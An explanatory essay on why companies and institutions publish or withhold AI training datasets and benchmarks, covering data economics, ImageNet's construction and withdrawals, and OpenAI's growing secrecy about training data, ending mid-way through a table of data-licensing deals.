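# Open datasets and public benchmarks under commercial pressure: who still publishes AI data, and why

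## What publishing data means, and how a company weighs it

An open dataset is data that anyone may download and use, under a stated licence, to train or study artificial intelligence (AI) models. A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, open to all and used to compare those models. Modern AI research relied on both as it developed, with university groups and companies training on the same photographs and texts and testing their models on the same benchmarks. Most leading AI companies now keep their training data secret, but some companies, charities and governments still publish datasets, and AI companies still pay for public benchmarks. Whether this openness can survive commercial pressure depends largely on what companies decide to do with data they already hold.

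### Datasets and benchmarks

A dataset can hold web pages, labelled photographs, recordings, computer programs or any other machine-readable material. To train a model, developers run it on such examples and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Developers of language models usually start with pretraining data, a very large body of text, images or code, and then use post-training data, a much smaller collection of worked answers, ratings and practice tasks that costs more per item. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026), volume drives the value of pretraining data, while developers pay premium prices for quality in post-training data.

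A benchmark is also a dataset, used to measure how well a model performs. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, define an AI benchmark as a set of test data combined with a metric. The test data is separate from the training data, and each item usually pairs a question with the right answer. The metric turns the model's answers into a score, often a single number such as the percentage correct.

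Benchmark scores are central to how companies launch and market their models. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. A score loses its meaning if the benchmark's questions leak into the model's training data, which researchers call contamination.

### Weights, data and descriptions

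When a company calls a model open, it has usually released the weights. Anyone can then download these trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and adapt it with further training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, points out that open weights come without the training dataset or the training code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model or look up whether a given book or benchmark question was in the training data.

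Publishing open data means releasing the examples themselves. A researcher can then search them, remove the bad ones, mix them with others and train a new model with a quite different design. This makes an open dataset useful even to people who have no interest in the publisher's own model.

A description of the data is much less than that, and two laws now require one. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" covering twelve points, including the sources of the data and whether the developer bought or licensed it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires a summary on a set template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline".

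OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model's training data in too little detail for anyone to train a model from it. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names one dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. For the sites that OpenAI's own crawler visited, it gives only types, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found no provider that named the specific websites it crawls.

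Smaller developers have written better training data summaries than large ones. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) gave top marks to the summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model. They argued that well-funded companies could certainly manage what small teams had managed, which would make the vagueness of other summaries a choice.

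The Open Source Initiative built its definition of open-source AI on the idea that a thorough description of training data can be useful. The definition requires enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", a phrase quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*. It does not require developers to release all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into open, public, obtainable and unshareable. Developers must share open data, say where to find data that is public or on sale, and describe in detail what they cannot share, such as patient records.

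The organisation argues that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to the tiny niche where all the data is free to copy. Its critics answer that without all the data, nobody can fully reproduce a model or check it for security. The disagreement is partly about what people want to do with a system. A hospital that wants to modify an existing system may manage with a description of the training data and its own records, but a researcher who wants to train a new one needs the data itself.

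### Why data is an odd thing to own

Data is nonrival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less of it for others. A thousand laboratories can train on the same text at the same time. Copies cost almost nothing to make, so a company that shares a dataset loses none of it. Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025) note in *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* that the same dataset can be sold to many buyers without degrading it.

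Sharing data does not use it up, and from society's point of view this is a reason to share it widely. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2020) link this property, called nonrivalry, to increasing returns and so to possible gains when many firms use the same data. They also explain that firms may hoard their data if they fear a competitor will displace them. Sharing can destroy the profit from data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that buyers pay a premium for exclusive access, and that the data's value falls as access spreads.

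Selling data is also odd, because a buyer has to see a dataset to judge it, and can then copy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think the problem is especially bad for data, because a buyer who inspects a physical good only learns about it, while a buyer who inspects data gets a perfect copy.

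Suppose a seller offers 50,000 medical questions with expert answers. A buyer who sees them all no longer needs to pay, but a buyer who sees only a hundred has to guess whether the rest are as good. Arrow expected buyers who can't judge the information to base their offers on the average value of such information in the past. An average price is too low for the owners of the best data, who may withdraw, and if they do, the quality of the data on offer drops.

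Firm property rights would solve the problem, since a buyer who copied the data without paying would still owe the money. Arrow doubted that any law could go that far, because using information productively reveals at least part of it. A buyer also cannot tell by inspecting the data whether the seller has the right to sell it. Contracts and brokers help. So does commissioning data from an expert, because no finished product exists to copy until the parties agree on terms. Some licensing deals reach hundreds of millions of dollars, but firms negotiate most deals case by case. A company with a useful dataset and no obvious buyer can realistically either keep it or publish it.

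### A rule for publishing

Such a company does better by publishing when:

**extra sales of its other products + reputation and hiring + outside improvements > lost lead over rivals + expected legal cost**

Each term is an amount of money the company gains or loses by publishing the data rather than keeping it to itself.

Extra sales come from complements, which are products that sell better when another product is cheap or plentiful. Free datasets help more people build models, and people who build models buy chips and rent computers. The company's gain is the profit on those sales, not the revenue. The benefits to reputation and hiring are harder to value in money. When laboratories widely use a dataset, its maker's name appears in their papers, and many researchers prefer an employer who lets them publish.

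A company can't be sure how many outside improvements, such as corrected errors or better filters, it will get by publishing data. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) compared about 1.4 million software projects on GitHub with a similar number of AI models on Hugging Face, and also drew on interviews with ten practitioners. People who discussed the software were largely trying to improve it, while people who discussed the models mostly wanted to use them. The interviewees attributed this partly to the cost of computing and partly to missing training data. A company that published its data might therefore get more help than one that published only weights, though outsiders would still need computing power to do much with the data.

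The other side of the rule is the lost lead, the profit a company would have earned while its rivals lacked the data. It is large when the data is hard to replace and the rivals want the same customers, and it shrinks as they gather equivalent data. Goodwin compares choosing and cleaning training data to a "secret recipe".

Expected legal cost is the chance of a claim multiplied by what the claim would cost. A company may already face claims for training on the data in private, so this estimate includes only the risk that publication adds. That added risk can be substantial. The Open Source Initiative says that laws permitting training often limit resharing of the same data, and its *Explaining the concept of Data information* calls the international distribution of large datasets "an endless nightmare".

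### Two companies with the same dataset

Suppose two companies have each spent $40 million (an invented figure) on identical collections of cleaned web text. One sells chips, and the other charges customers for each use of its own model.

| Term of the rule (invented figures) | Chip seller | Access seller |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales of other products | 60 | 3 |
| Reputation and hiring | 5 | 5 |
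| Outside improvements | 10 | 10 |
| **Total gains** | **75** | **18** |
| Lost lead over rivals | 5 | 80 |
| Expected legal cost | 10 | 10 |
| **Total losses** | **15** | **90** |
| **Net result of publishing** | **+60** | **−72** |

The chip seller expects free data to bring in new model builders, who will buy $120 million of chips, half of it profit. The data would help rival chipmakers little. The access seller expects that withholding the data will keep its model ahead of competitors for four months, each worth $20 million. Both estimate a 5 per cent chance of a legal claim costing $200 million. Only the chip seller publishes, although the data, the legal risk and the goodwill are the same for both.

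The two companies also respond to different changes. If a court removed the legal risk, the access seller would still lose $62 million by publishing. It would gain from publishing once rivals were within about twelve days of matching the data, because its lead would then be worth less than $8 million. The chip seller would publish unless the chance of a claim passed 35 per cent, the point at which the legal cost would equal its gain.

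Actual companies give similar reasons. NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from AI chips and the systems around them, publishes both models and datasets. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president there, said in the Interconnects newsletter interview *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* that this was a business decision and had nothing to do with charity, and that "the model is not the thing that runs our business". By contrast, an interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* said that startups selling access are unlikely to release their models because "for small companies, the model itself is all they have". That remark concerned weights, but it should apply at least as strongly to data that a rival could use to train its own model. A company that sells both computing and model access could both gain and lose large sums by publishing, and the rule gives no answer until somebody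 estimates them.

### The money already spent

The table leaves out the $40 million each company spent on its dataset. Neither secrecy nor publication will recover that money, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. It matters earlier, when a company decides whether to build the dataset. The company then compares the cost with what the data will earn under the better of the two options. For the chip seller, that is $65 million, the gains from publishing minus the legal cost. For the access seller, it is the $80 million lead, if the data has no other value to it.

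If the dataset costs $40 million to build, both companies build it, and the chip seller publishes its copy. At $70 million, only the access seller builds it, and keeps it secret. At $100 million, neither company builds it, although the chip seller would publish the dataset if someone gave it a copy.

A law that forced publication would not solve this problem. The access seller could then expect only $8 million from a dataset that costs $40 million, so it would not make the dataset. Arrow described the same problem for inventions. Free distribution makes the best use of existing information but offers "no incentive for investment in research". Exclusive rights provide that incentive, but too few people then use the result.

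One way to cover the cost of an open dataset is to find money that does not depend on sales. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas trace today's open datasets to public funding, regulatory mandates and voluntary contribution. A company can also publish data that it needed anyway. Catanzaro said that NVIDIA builds its Nemotron models mainly to learn what chips to design. If the datasets come from work that the company would have paid for regardless, publishing them does not have to repay the cost of making them.

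The main views about the future of open data differ over which of these quantities is decisive. People who think companies withhold training data because of competition point to the lost lead, and those who blame the law point to expected legal cost. Those who think some companies gain by publishing point to extra sales of other products. The case for public or charitable money starts from the cost of making the data, which the publishing rule leaves out. Those who expect companies to keep paying for public benchmarks point to reputation and outside improvements, since publishing a test gives away much less of a company's lead than publishing its training data.

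## How ImageNet was built, paid for and given away

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that a team at Princeton, and later Stanford, began building in 2007. Researchers trained and compared image-recognition programs on it throughout the 2010s, and people usually cite it as an example of a time when AI data was free. Its makers had little to lose by giving it away. Large companies were less open in those years, publishing some datasets and keeping others private.

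### Nouns, search engines and paid votes

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision specialist, joined Princeton as an assistant professor in January 2007. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that her neighbour there was Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who had spent twenty years on WordNet. WordNet is a database of English words that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "husky" falls under "working dog", then "dog", and eventually "mammal". Li decided to illustrate each of its nouns with hundreds of photographs.

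Most of Li's colleagues were trying to improve algorithms. Li and Krishna recall in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (2022) that the most popular dataset for recognising objects covered only twenty kinds. Li's team assumed that even the best algorithm would do badly if its training data did not reflect the variety of the real world.

To gather pictures for *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) sent each noun to several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand images per query, so they added words from the category above (searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet") and repeated the queries in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average. Most were wrong, because only around a tenth of image search results matched the query.

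People therefore had to check the candidate images. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, and three people to look at every image. That makes 1.2 billion judgements. At two judgements a second, one person working nonstop would need about 19 years.

In the summer of 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone can pay people to do small tasks. Each worker saw a definition of a category, with a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on the pictures that matched. Some workers did not read the definition, so the team added a short quiz about it.

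Workers also disagreed, particularly about fine distinctions. Deng and colleagues dealt with this by letting the number of votes vary with the difficulty of the category:

1. For each category, at least ten people voted on a small random sample of the images.
2. From those votes, the team calculated how likely an image was to be correct after any given combination of yes and no votes.
3. For every remaining image, they kept collecting votes until this probability passed a fixed threshold.

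For example, two yes votes made it 97 per cent likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83 per cent likely that it showed a Burmese cat. A third yes vote raised the Burmese cat figure to 90 per cent. With a threshold of 95 per cent, two yes votes were enough to accept a picture of a cat, but a Burmese cat needed more than three. An independent group later checked 80 categories and found that 99.7 per cent of the images were correctly labelled.

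The collection grew quickly once the paid voting began. Li gives its size as zero images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million in April 2010. The 2009 paper reported 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and the team hoped to reach about 50 million within two years but never did. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, still far more than any other hand-checked image dataset. *Large-Scale Visual Recognition Powered by Big Data and Big Crowd* (Li, 2013) reported that more than 50,000 workers had looked at over 160 million candidates and made over 550 million yes-or-no decisions, or between three and four per candidate. About one candidate in eleven was kept.

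### Who paid

The team's papers and talks give no total cost for ImageNet, but they allow a rough upper limit. Li's 2013 slides estimate that using graduate students, an option the team rejected, would have cost more than $2 million over 20 years.

Prices on Mechanical Turk were low. Lecture slides at Georgia Tech reproduce a 2008 calculation by Alexander Sorokin, who was an early user of the marketplace for labelling images, in which 100,000 tasks cost $5,000, or five cents each. Each ImageNet task showed a worker a whole set of images, so a single decision cost much less than a task. At five cents per decision, ImageNet's 550 million decisions would have cost $27.5 million. If the crowd cost less than the $2 million estimate for students, each decision cost under 0.4 cents.

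Fei-Fei Li struggled to find money for ImageNet. In her memoir, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she wrote that her laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". She has also said that the project won none of the federal grants she applied for.

General research support paid for ImageNet, a good part of it from companies. In the 2009 paper, Deng and colleagues thanked the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo for grants to Kai Li, a senior Princeton professor who had joined the project, and Microsoft and Google for grants to Fei-Fei Li. Fellowships supported two other authors. On the project's website, the team later thanked Google, NVIDIA, the NSF, Amazon's search subsidiary A9, and the two universities. Google and Microsoft were funding researchers whose work interested them,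 and neither acquired an exclusive claim on the result, so each helped pay for data the other could use.

### The annual challenge and AlexNet

The 2009 paper attracted little attention, and the conference that accepted it gave the team a poster instead of a talk. To interest other researchers, Li and her colleagues started an annual competition in 2010, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. They modelled it on PASCAL VOC, an older European contest, but used 1,000 categories instead of 20.

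The organisers gave every team the same training set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. They then collected new photographs for the test and published them without labels. Each team ran its program on the test images and uploaded the predictions to a server for scoring. The hidden labels were a held-out set, meaning questions or answers that a benchmark's makers keep secret so that nobody can train on them. Russakovsky and colleagues note that the organisers released the 2010 test labels afterwards but have kept those of later years hidden.

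The main measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which none of a program's five guesses matched the official label. Allowing five guesses made the test fairer, since a photograph labelled "dog" might also show a ball and a sofa.

In the first year, 11 teams made 35 submissions (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*). A team from the electronics company NEC and two universities won with an error rate of 28.2 per cent. Xerox's European laboratory won in 2011 with 25.8 per cent. Both teams fed hand-designed features into a standard statistical classifier. Li began to wonder whether the critics of her large dataset had been right.

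In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a neural network later known as AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters and was trained on two graphics chips made for video games. Its top-5 error was 16.4 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The Toronto team also submitted a version trained on additional ImageNet pictures, which reached 15.3 per cent. Accounts of the contest often quote only this lower figure, but 16.4 per cent is the like-for-like comparison. Li and Krishna write that AlexNet's accuracy was 41 per cent higher than the runner-up's, which overstates the result. The version trained on extra data had an error rate roughly 41 per cent lower than the runner-up's, but its accuracy was 84.7 per cent against 73.8 per cent.

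| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues. The last two are from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which compares them with a human error of about 5 per cent. That human figure comes from a small experiment in which Russakovsky and colleagues asked two people to label test images. One practised on 500 images and got 5.1 per cent wrong, and the other practised on 100 and got 12 per cent wrong. Much of the human error came from confusing similar breeds and species, such as the 120 kinds of dog among the categories.

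Neural networks were decades old by 2012. Olga Russakovsky, who helped run the contest, told Schwarz that "Without the data, you can't get the results". Graphics chips were just as necessary, since Krizhevsky could not have trained such a large network without them. ImageNet contributed a dataset large enough to make a big network worthwhile and public enough for everyone to see the result.

Others earned most of the money that followed. ImageNet's makers had sold nothing and had no claim on what Hinton's team or NVIDIA gained. Hinton and his two students formed a company, which Google bought within months for $44 million. NVIDIA's chips became the standard equipment for training neural networks, and the company's market value rose from under $10 billion in 2012 to more than $3 trillion by the time Understanding AI published its account of ImageNet.

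Alex Berg, one of the organisers of the ImageNet contest, has recalled that the team tried to retire the classification task in 2014, but that firms including Google and Facebook objected because they liked having one number to point to. The organisers stopped running the contest in 2017 and passed it to Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions.

### Why release was an easy choice

ImageNet's makers had every incentive to publish it. Academic careers depend on citations, and researchers are unlikely to cite a dataset they cannot use. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) lists "free of charge" among the original design goals, along with high resolution and accurate labels. It says free access was meant to allow immediate use and create a sense of community. By 2017 the project's two main papers had 4,386 and 2,847 citations. The paper on AlexNet had 13,259, which fits Russakovsky's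 remark to Schwarz that "Prestige comes from building models". Building a dataset was less likely to advance a career than building a model, but a researcher who had built one could earn credit for it only by sharing it.

The team, a university laboratory, also had no image-recognition service to protect, so it lost no customers when rivals trained on its pictures. A benchmark becomes more useful as more groups compete on it, because a score means little until other people have tried the same test.

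Free release was a choice even then. Deng and colleagues compared ImageNet with two less open datasets. Lotus Hill, a set of about 50,000 carefully outlined images, was available only by purchase. Players of the ESP Game, an online game, had labelled millions of pictures, but only 60,000 of those pictures were public.

Labels were cheap because the work needed no training; almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a sunflower. Li and Krishna point out that this method fails for medical images, because people who can label a tumour are scarce and expensive and regulation restricts who may see the data. ImageNet's low cost therefore depended on its subject as well as on Mechanical Turk, so it is a poor guide to the price of the expert-written examples that AI developers now commission.

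Finally, the team gave little attention to copyright. The 2009 paper explains in detail how they downloaded and checked the pictures but does not discuss permission from the photographers or the people photographed. Few people then expected such a collection to have commercial value. A university project that charged nothing was also an unpromising target for a lawsuit, whereas authors and publishers can now sue wealthy AI companies over the data used to train language models.

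### Free, within limits

ImageNet states on its website that it does not own the copyright in the images and "only compiles an accurate list of web images" for each WordNet category. Researchers and teachers can get the images through the site, under conditions, for non-commercial research or education.

Sharing a dataset as a list of web addresses avoids copying anyone's photographs, but addresses stop working as pages disappear, so two teams that download the images a year apart end up with different data. Supplying the images keeps comparisons fair but means distributing other people's work. By limiting access to research and teaching, the ImageNet team could argue that it was doing photographers no commercial harm.

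By a strict standard, ImageNet is therefore not fully open. Anyone may read the list, but a company has no stated right to use the pictures to build a product. In practice, companies used ImageNet anyway. Google and Microsoft researchers won the challenge, and Li and Krishna write that almost every computer vision method now uses models pretrained on ImageNet. A dataset's influence can spread well beyond its licence because people can share a trained model without sharing the photographs.

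### What companies published and what they kept

Large technology companies published image datasets in the same period. Microsoft backed COCO, which Russakovsky and colleagues describe as having more than 328,000 images with 2.5 million objects outlined by hand. In 2016 Google released Open Images, with about 9 million images in 6,000 categories. Google chose photographs whose owners had listed them under a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse with credit. It was more careful about the law than the ImageNet team had been, perhaps because a company that can pay damages is more likely to be sued.

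Google kept its largest image collection, JFT, private. Its researchers were reporting results from this set of labelled web images by 2015. Two years later, the version they used held roughly 300 million pictures, about twenty times as many as ImageNet, which software had labelled automatically. Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained on it and found that performance on vision tasks kept rising with each tenfold increase in data. Researchers outside Google could not repeat the experiment because they had no access to JFT. Li and Deng quoted the finding in their 2017 talk as evidence that the size of a dataset mattered.

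| Dataset | Maker | Images | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Princeton and Stanford | 14 million | Non-commercial research and education |
| COCO | Microsoft and university partners | 328,000 | Public |
| Open Images | Google | 9 million | Public |
| JFT (2017 version) | Google | 300 million | Google only |

Google released a medium-sized dataset, which brought it goodwill and gave outsiders a common test, but withheld the one that gave its own models an advantage. The publishing rule predicts this pattern, though Google may also have wanted to avoid the legal risk of distributing hundreds of millions of web pictures. Google, Facebook and Amazon all built internal datasets from their users' photographs, voice clips and text.

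During the open period, universities shared their datasets, but companies shared only some of theirs. The public datasets were good enough to train leading models for several years, which made the private ones easy to overlook.

### Complaints, corrections and withdrawals

Some public datasets later disappeared or shrank, and the Netflix Prize data was an early case. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by its customers, with the names removed, and offered $1 million to the first team that improved its recommendations by 10 per cent. Thousands of teams took part. Then Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, of the University of Texas, identified some customers by matching their ratings with reviews posted under real names on a public film site. Customers sued in 2009. Netflix settled the following year and cancelled a planned second contest, and it no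 longer offers the ratings.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected the 80 million very small pictures in Tiny Images by sending WordNet's nouns to search engines, much as Li's team did, but without asking people to check the results. Those nouns include racist and sexual slurs. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane drew attention to pictures filed under the slurs, and the dataset's creators withdrew it and asked others to delete their copies. They said it was too large, and its pictures too small, to clean by eye.

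ImageNet had inherited the same vocabulary. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reviews the criticism, including a 2019 study by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen of the categories that sorted photographs of people under insults, or under labels such as "debtor" that no picture can show. The ImageNet team responded by cutting the person categories from 2,832 to 158. The revised version, released in 2021, has 13.2 million images, about 7 per cent fewer. The team then found 562,626 faces in the smaller set used for the challenge and published a version with the faces blurred. Models tested on the blurred pictures lost very little accuracy.

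Luccioni and Crawford think these repairs fell short, because they still found disturbing images and dubious categories in the 2021 release. They also examined 65 models trained on ImageNet in a popular software library and found that only one had used that release, although 20 dated from after it. Another 24 had used the 2011 version, which the official site no longer offers. A publisher who withdraws a dataset cannot recall existing copies, so withdrawal mainly affects people who agree to stop using it.

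Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that this kind of criticism has made openness harder. He listed the Netflix Prize, Tiny Images and ImageNet as public datasets that were removed, suspended or weakened because of critics' doubtful objections. The largest companies, he wrote, went on training in private on whatever they liked, including pirated books, and could afford the lawyers to defend it. In his view, academics lost their data while the companies' position grew stronger.

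Recht is right that the burden falls unevenly. Publishing data invites inspection, and inspection leads to complaints, so the fear of complaints is one of the burdens of publishing. But his three examples differ a good deal. Netflix exposed paying customers' viewing habits without their consent, which a court might well have found unlawful. ImageNet kept 93 per cent of its images and remains available, and the 1,000 categories that most researchers use lost almost nothing. Only Tiny Images fits his account closely, and even in that case the creators judged that they could not repair the dataset.

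Google was keeping JFT private years before the disputes of 2019 and 2020 over slurs and faces, so those disputes cannot have been its original reason. The earlier Netflix lawsuit may well have discouraged companies from releasing customer records. Nobody outside Google has been able to search JFT for slurs or for the faces of people who never agreed to appear in it, so critics have not been able to publish a comparable list of its faults.

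## The view that competition has closed training data

Google published Open Images but not its larger collection, JFT. Companies that sell access to language models now publish hardly any of their training data, and one explanation is competition. If rivals can buy the same chips and use similar model designs, a model's advantage depends largely on its data, and publishing the data would give that advantage away. OpenAI is the best-documented example, because it used to describe its training data in some detail.

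### What OpenAI disclosed from 2019 to 2026

Jessica Talisman recounts in *When the Commons Disappears* that OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early language model, gave the model's size and design and described its training text, a collection called WebText. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), also from OpenAI, WebText consisted of web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, if the link had at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of approval.

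*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the May 2020 paper on GPT-3, gave the amount of text from each source of training data and how heavily the model trained on it.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of the text | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2, an extended WebText | 19 | 4% | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% |
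| Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% |

The two shares differ because OpenAI repeated the sources it thought were better. The model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but saw less than half of the Common Crawl text. OpenAI also described in the paper how it cleaned Common Crawl. It kept pages that resembled high-quality reference texts and removed near-duplicates, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

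Outsiders still could not rebuild GPT-3's whole training mix. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI never released Books1 or Books2, which together supplied 16 per cent of it.

But they could copy WebText. The volunteers who built *The Pile* (2021), a free collection of mostly English text, included their own version, OpenWebText2. They also used Reddit votes to choose links, extended the collection to 2020 and published the code to reproduce it. Microsoft and NVIDIA then trained a model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) shows that OpenWebText2 supplied 19.3 per cent of the model's training mix, close to the 22 per cent that WebText2 had supplied for GPT-3. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, but any company could have done the same, because OpenAI's papers described the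 method in a few sentences.

The change came in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-4 on public data, such as internet text, and on licensed data, but gave no further details of "dataset construction". It also withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such large models. It planned to tell some outside parties more so that they could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

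The few other facts about training data in the report concerned benchmarks. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on part of a set of school mathematics problems that it also used as a benchmark. It had also accidentally trained the model on parts of another benchmark, so it left out those results. The company still released Evals, its software for running benchmarks, free of charge.

Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained on Twitter that OpenAI disclosed nothing about what was in its training set, according to an article in The Verge reproduced on downes.ca. He was exaggerating only slightly. Other critics in the article thought that secrecy made it harder to develop safeguards against the dangers of systems like GPT-4. Safety is therefore an argument for disclosure as well as for secrecy, since outsiders who cannot see the data cannot check what dangerous material a model has learned from.

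Ilya Sutskever, one of the makers of AlexNet and by then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge the next day. By Talisman's account, he said that "training data is technology" and expected that open-sourcing AI would soon look "just not wise". If a dataset is technology, a company has no more duty to publish it than to publish its source code or manufacturing methods, which firms routinely keep secret.

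Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, but the company kept the policy. Talisman found nothing about parameters, computing or training data in OpenAI's August 2025 document on GPT-5. In 2026 the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the model, still named three broad kinds of source: the public internet, partner organisations, and OpenAI's users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, omitted that list. Its one sentence on training data mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information.

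The summary that OpenAI had to write for the same model under European Union law is more informative than the system card. Besides web pages, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on some customers' interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, material written by its own earlier models, and examples it commissioned from experienced professionals. The summary gives no proportions, so readers cannot tell whether web pages or commissioned examples mattered more. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI reported that 22 per cent of GPT-3's training mix came from pages linked on Reddit.

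### Why data is worth hiding

To train a model, a developer needs a model design, computing power and data. Around 2020, companies could easily get similar designs and chips. OpenAI reused GPT-2's design for GPT-3 with one modification, and the GPT-3 paper cited earlier work that found performance did not depend strongly on the exact design settings. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100 chips, which other companies could buy.

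Developers also trained on much of the same raw text. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) notes that Common Crawl supplied most of the training data for GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA and the open model BLOOM. It adds that competition to build better models has made the search for good text crucial.

Each company contributed its own choices about which 1 per cent or so of the crawled text to keep, how often to repeat each source, and what private material to buy. Good choices take a long time to find, because developers have to train trial models on different mixtures and compare the results, but a rival could copy the finished dataset in the time it takes to download.

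*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that a Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing the data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. A rival with a copy of the processed data could have avoided the largest expense. The proportions may be quite different for a leading model, and they vary even among small ones. Writer, which sells models to businesses, reported spending about $6 million on computing and $1.5 million on research, and Wan and colleagues counted none of that as data costs.

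Leading AI companies also have a short lead to protect. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla had estimated in July 2026 that open models handled roughly a third of AI use but earned only 4 per cent of the revenue. Once anyone can download a model, any computing firm can offer it to customers, which pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. A company that published its training data but kept its weights private would still help competitors build a close substitute, and when its lead is only about four months, even a few weeks' help is expensive.

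Companies differ in more than their data. They spend very different sums on computing, and the leading ones have kept their model designs secret since 2023, so outsiders cannot check how similar those designs still are. Design can still matter a great deal. In 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described a method that, according to Talisman, cut the memory its model uses to keep track of a conversation by 93 per cent. DeepSeek published that method in full but kept its training data private. It may have thought the data harder for others to replace, or it may have feared lawsuits.

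### What companies pay for data

Companies used to collect most of their training text for free. Many now also buy it through licensing deals, contracts that let them train on existing data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the known terms of the larger deals, including the following.

| Seller | Buyer | Material | Reported price | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Newspaper archives and articles | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | Yes |
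| Reddit | Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year | No |
| Shutterstock | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | Stock images and video | $25–30 million per deal | No |
| Wiley | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Perplexity | Scientific publications | $23 million | No |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | Magazine archives | At least $16 million a year | No |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | Journals and textbooks | About $10 million | No |
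| Freepik | Unnamed AI firms | About 200 million images | About $6 million, or 2–4 cents an image | No |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title, half of it for the author | No |

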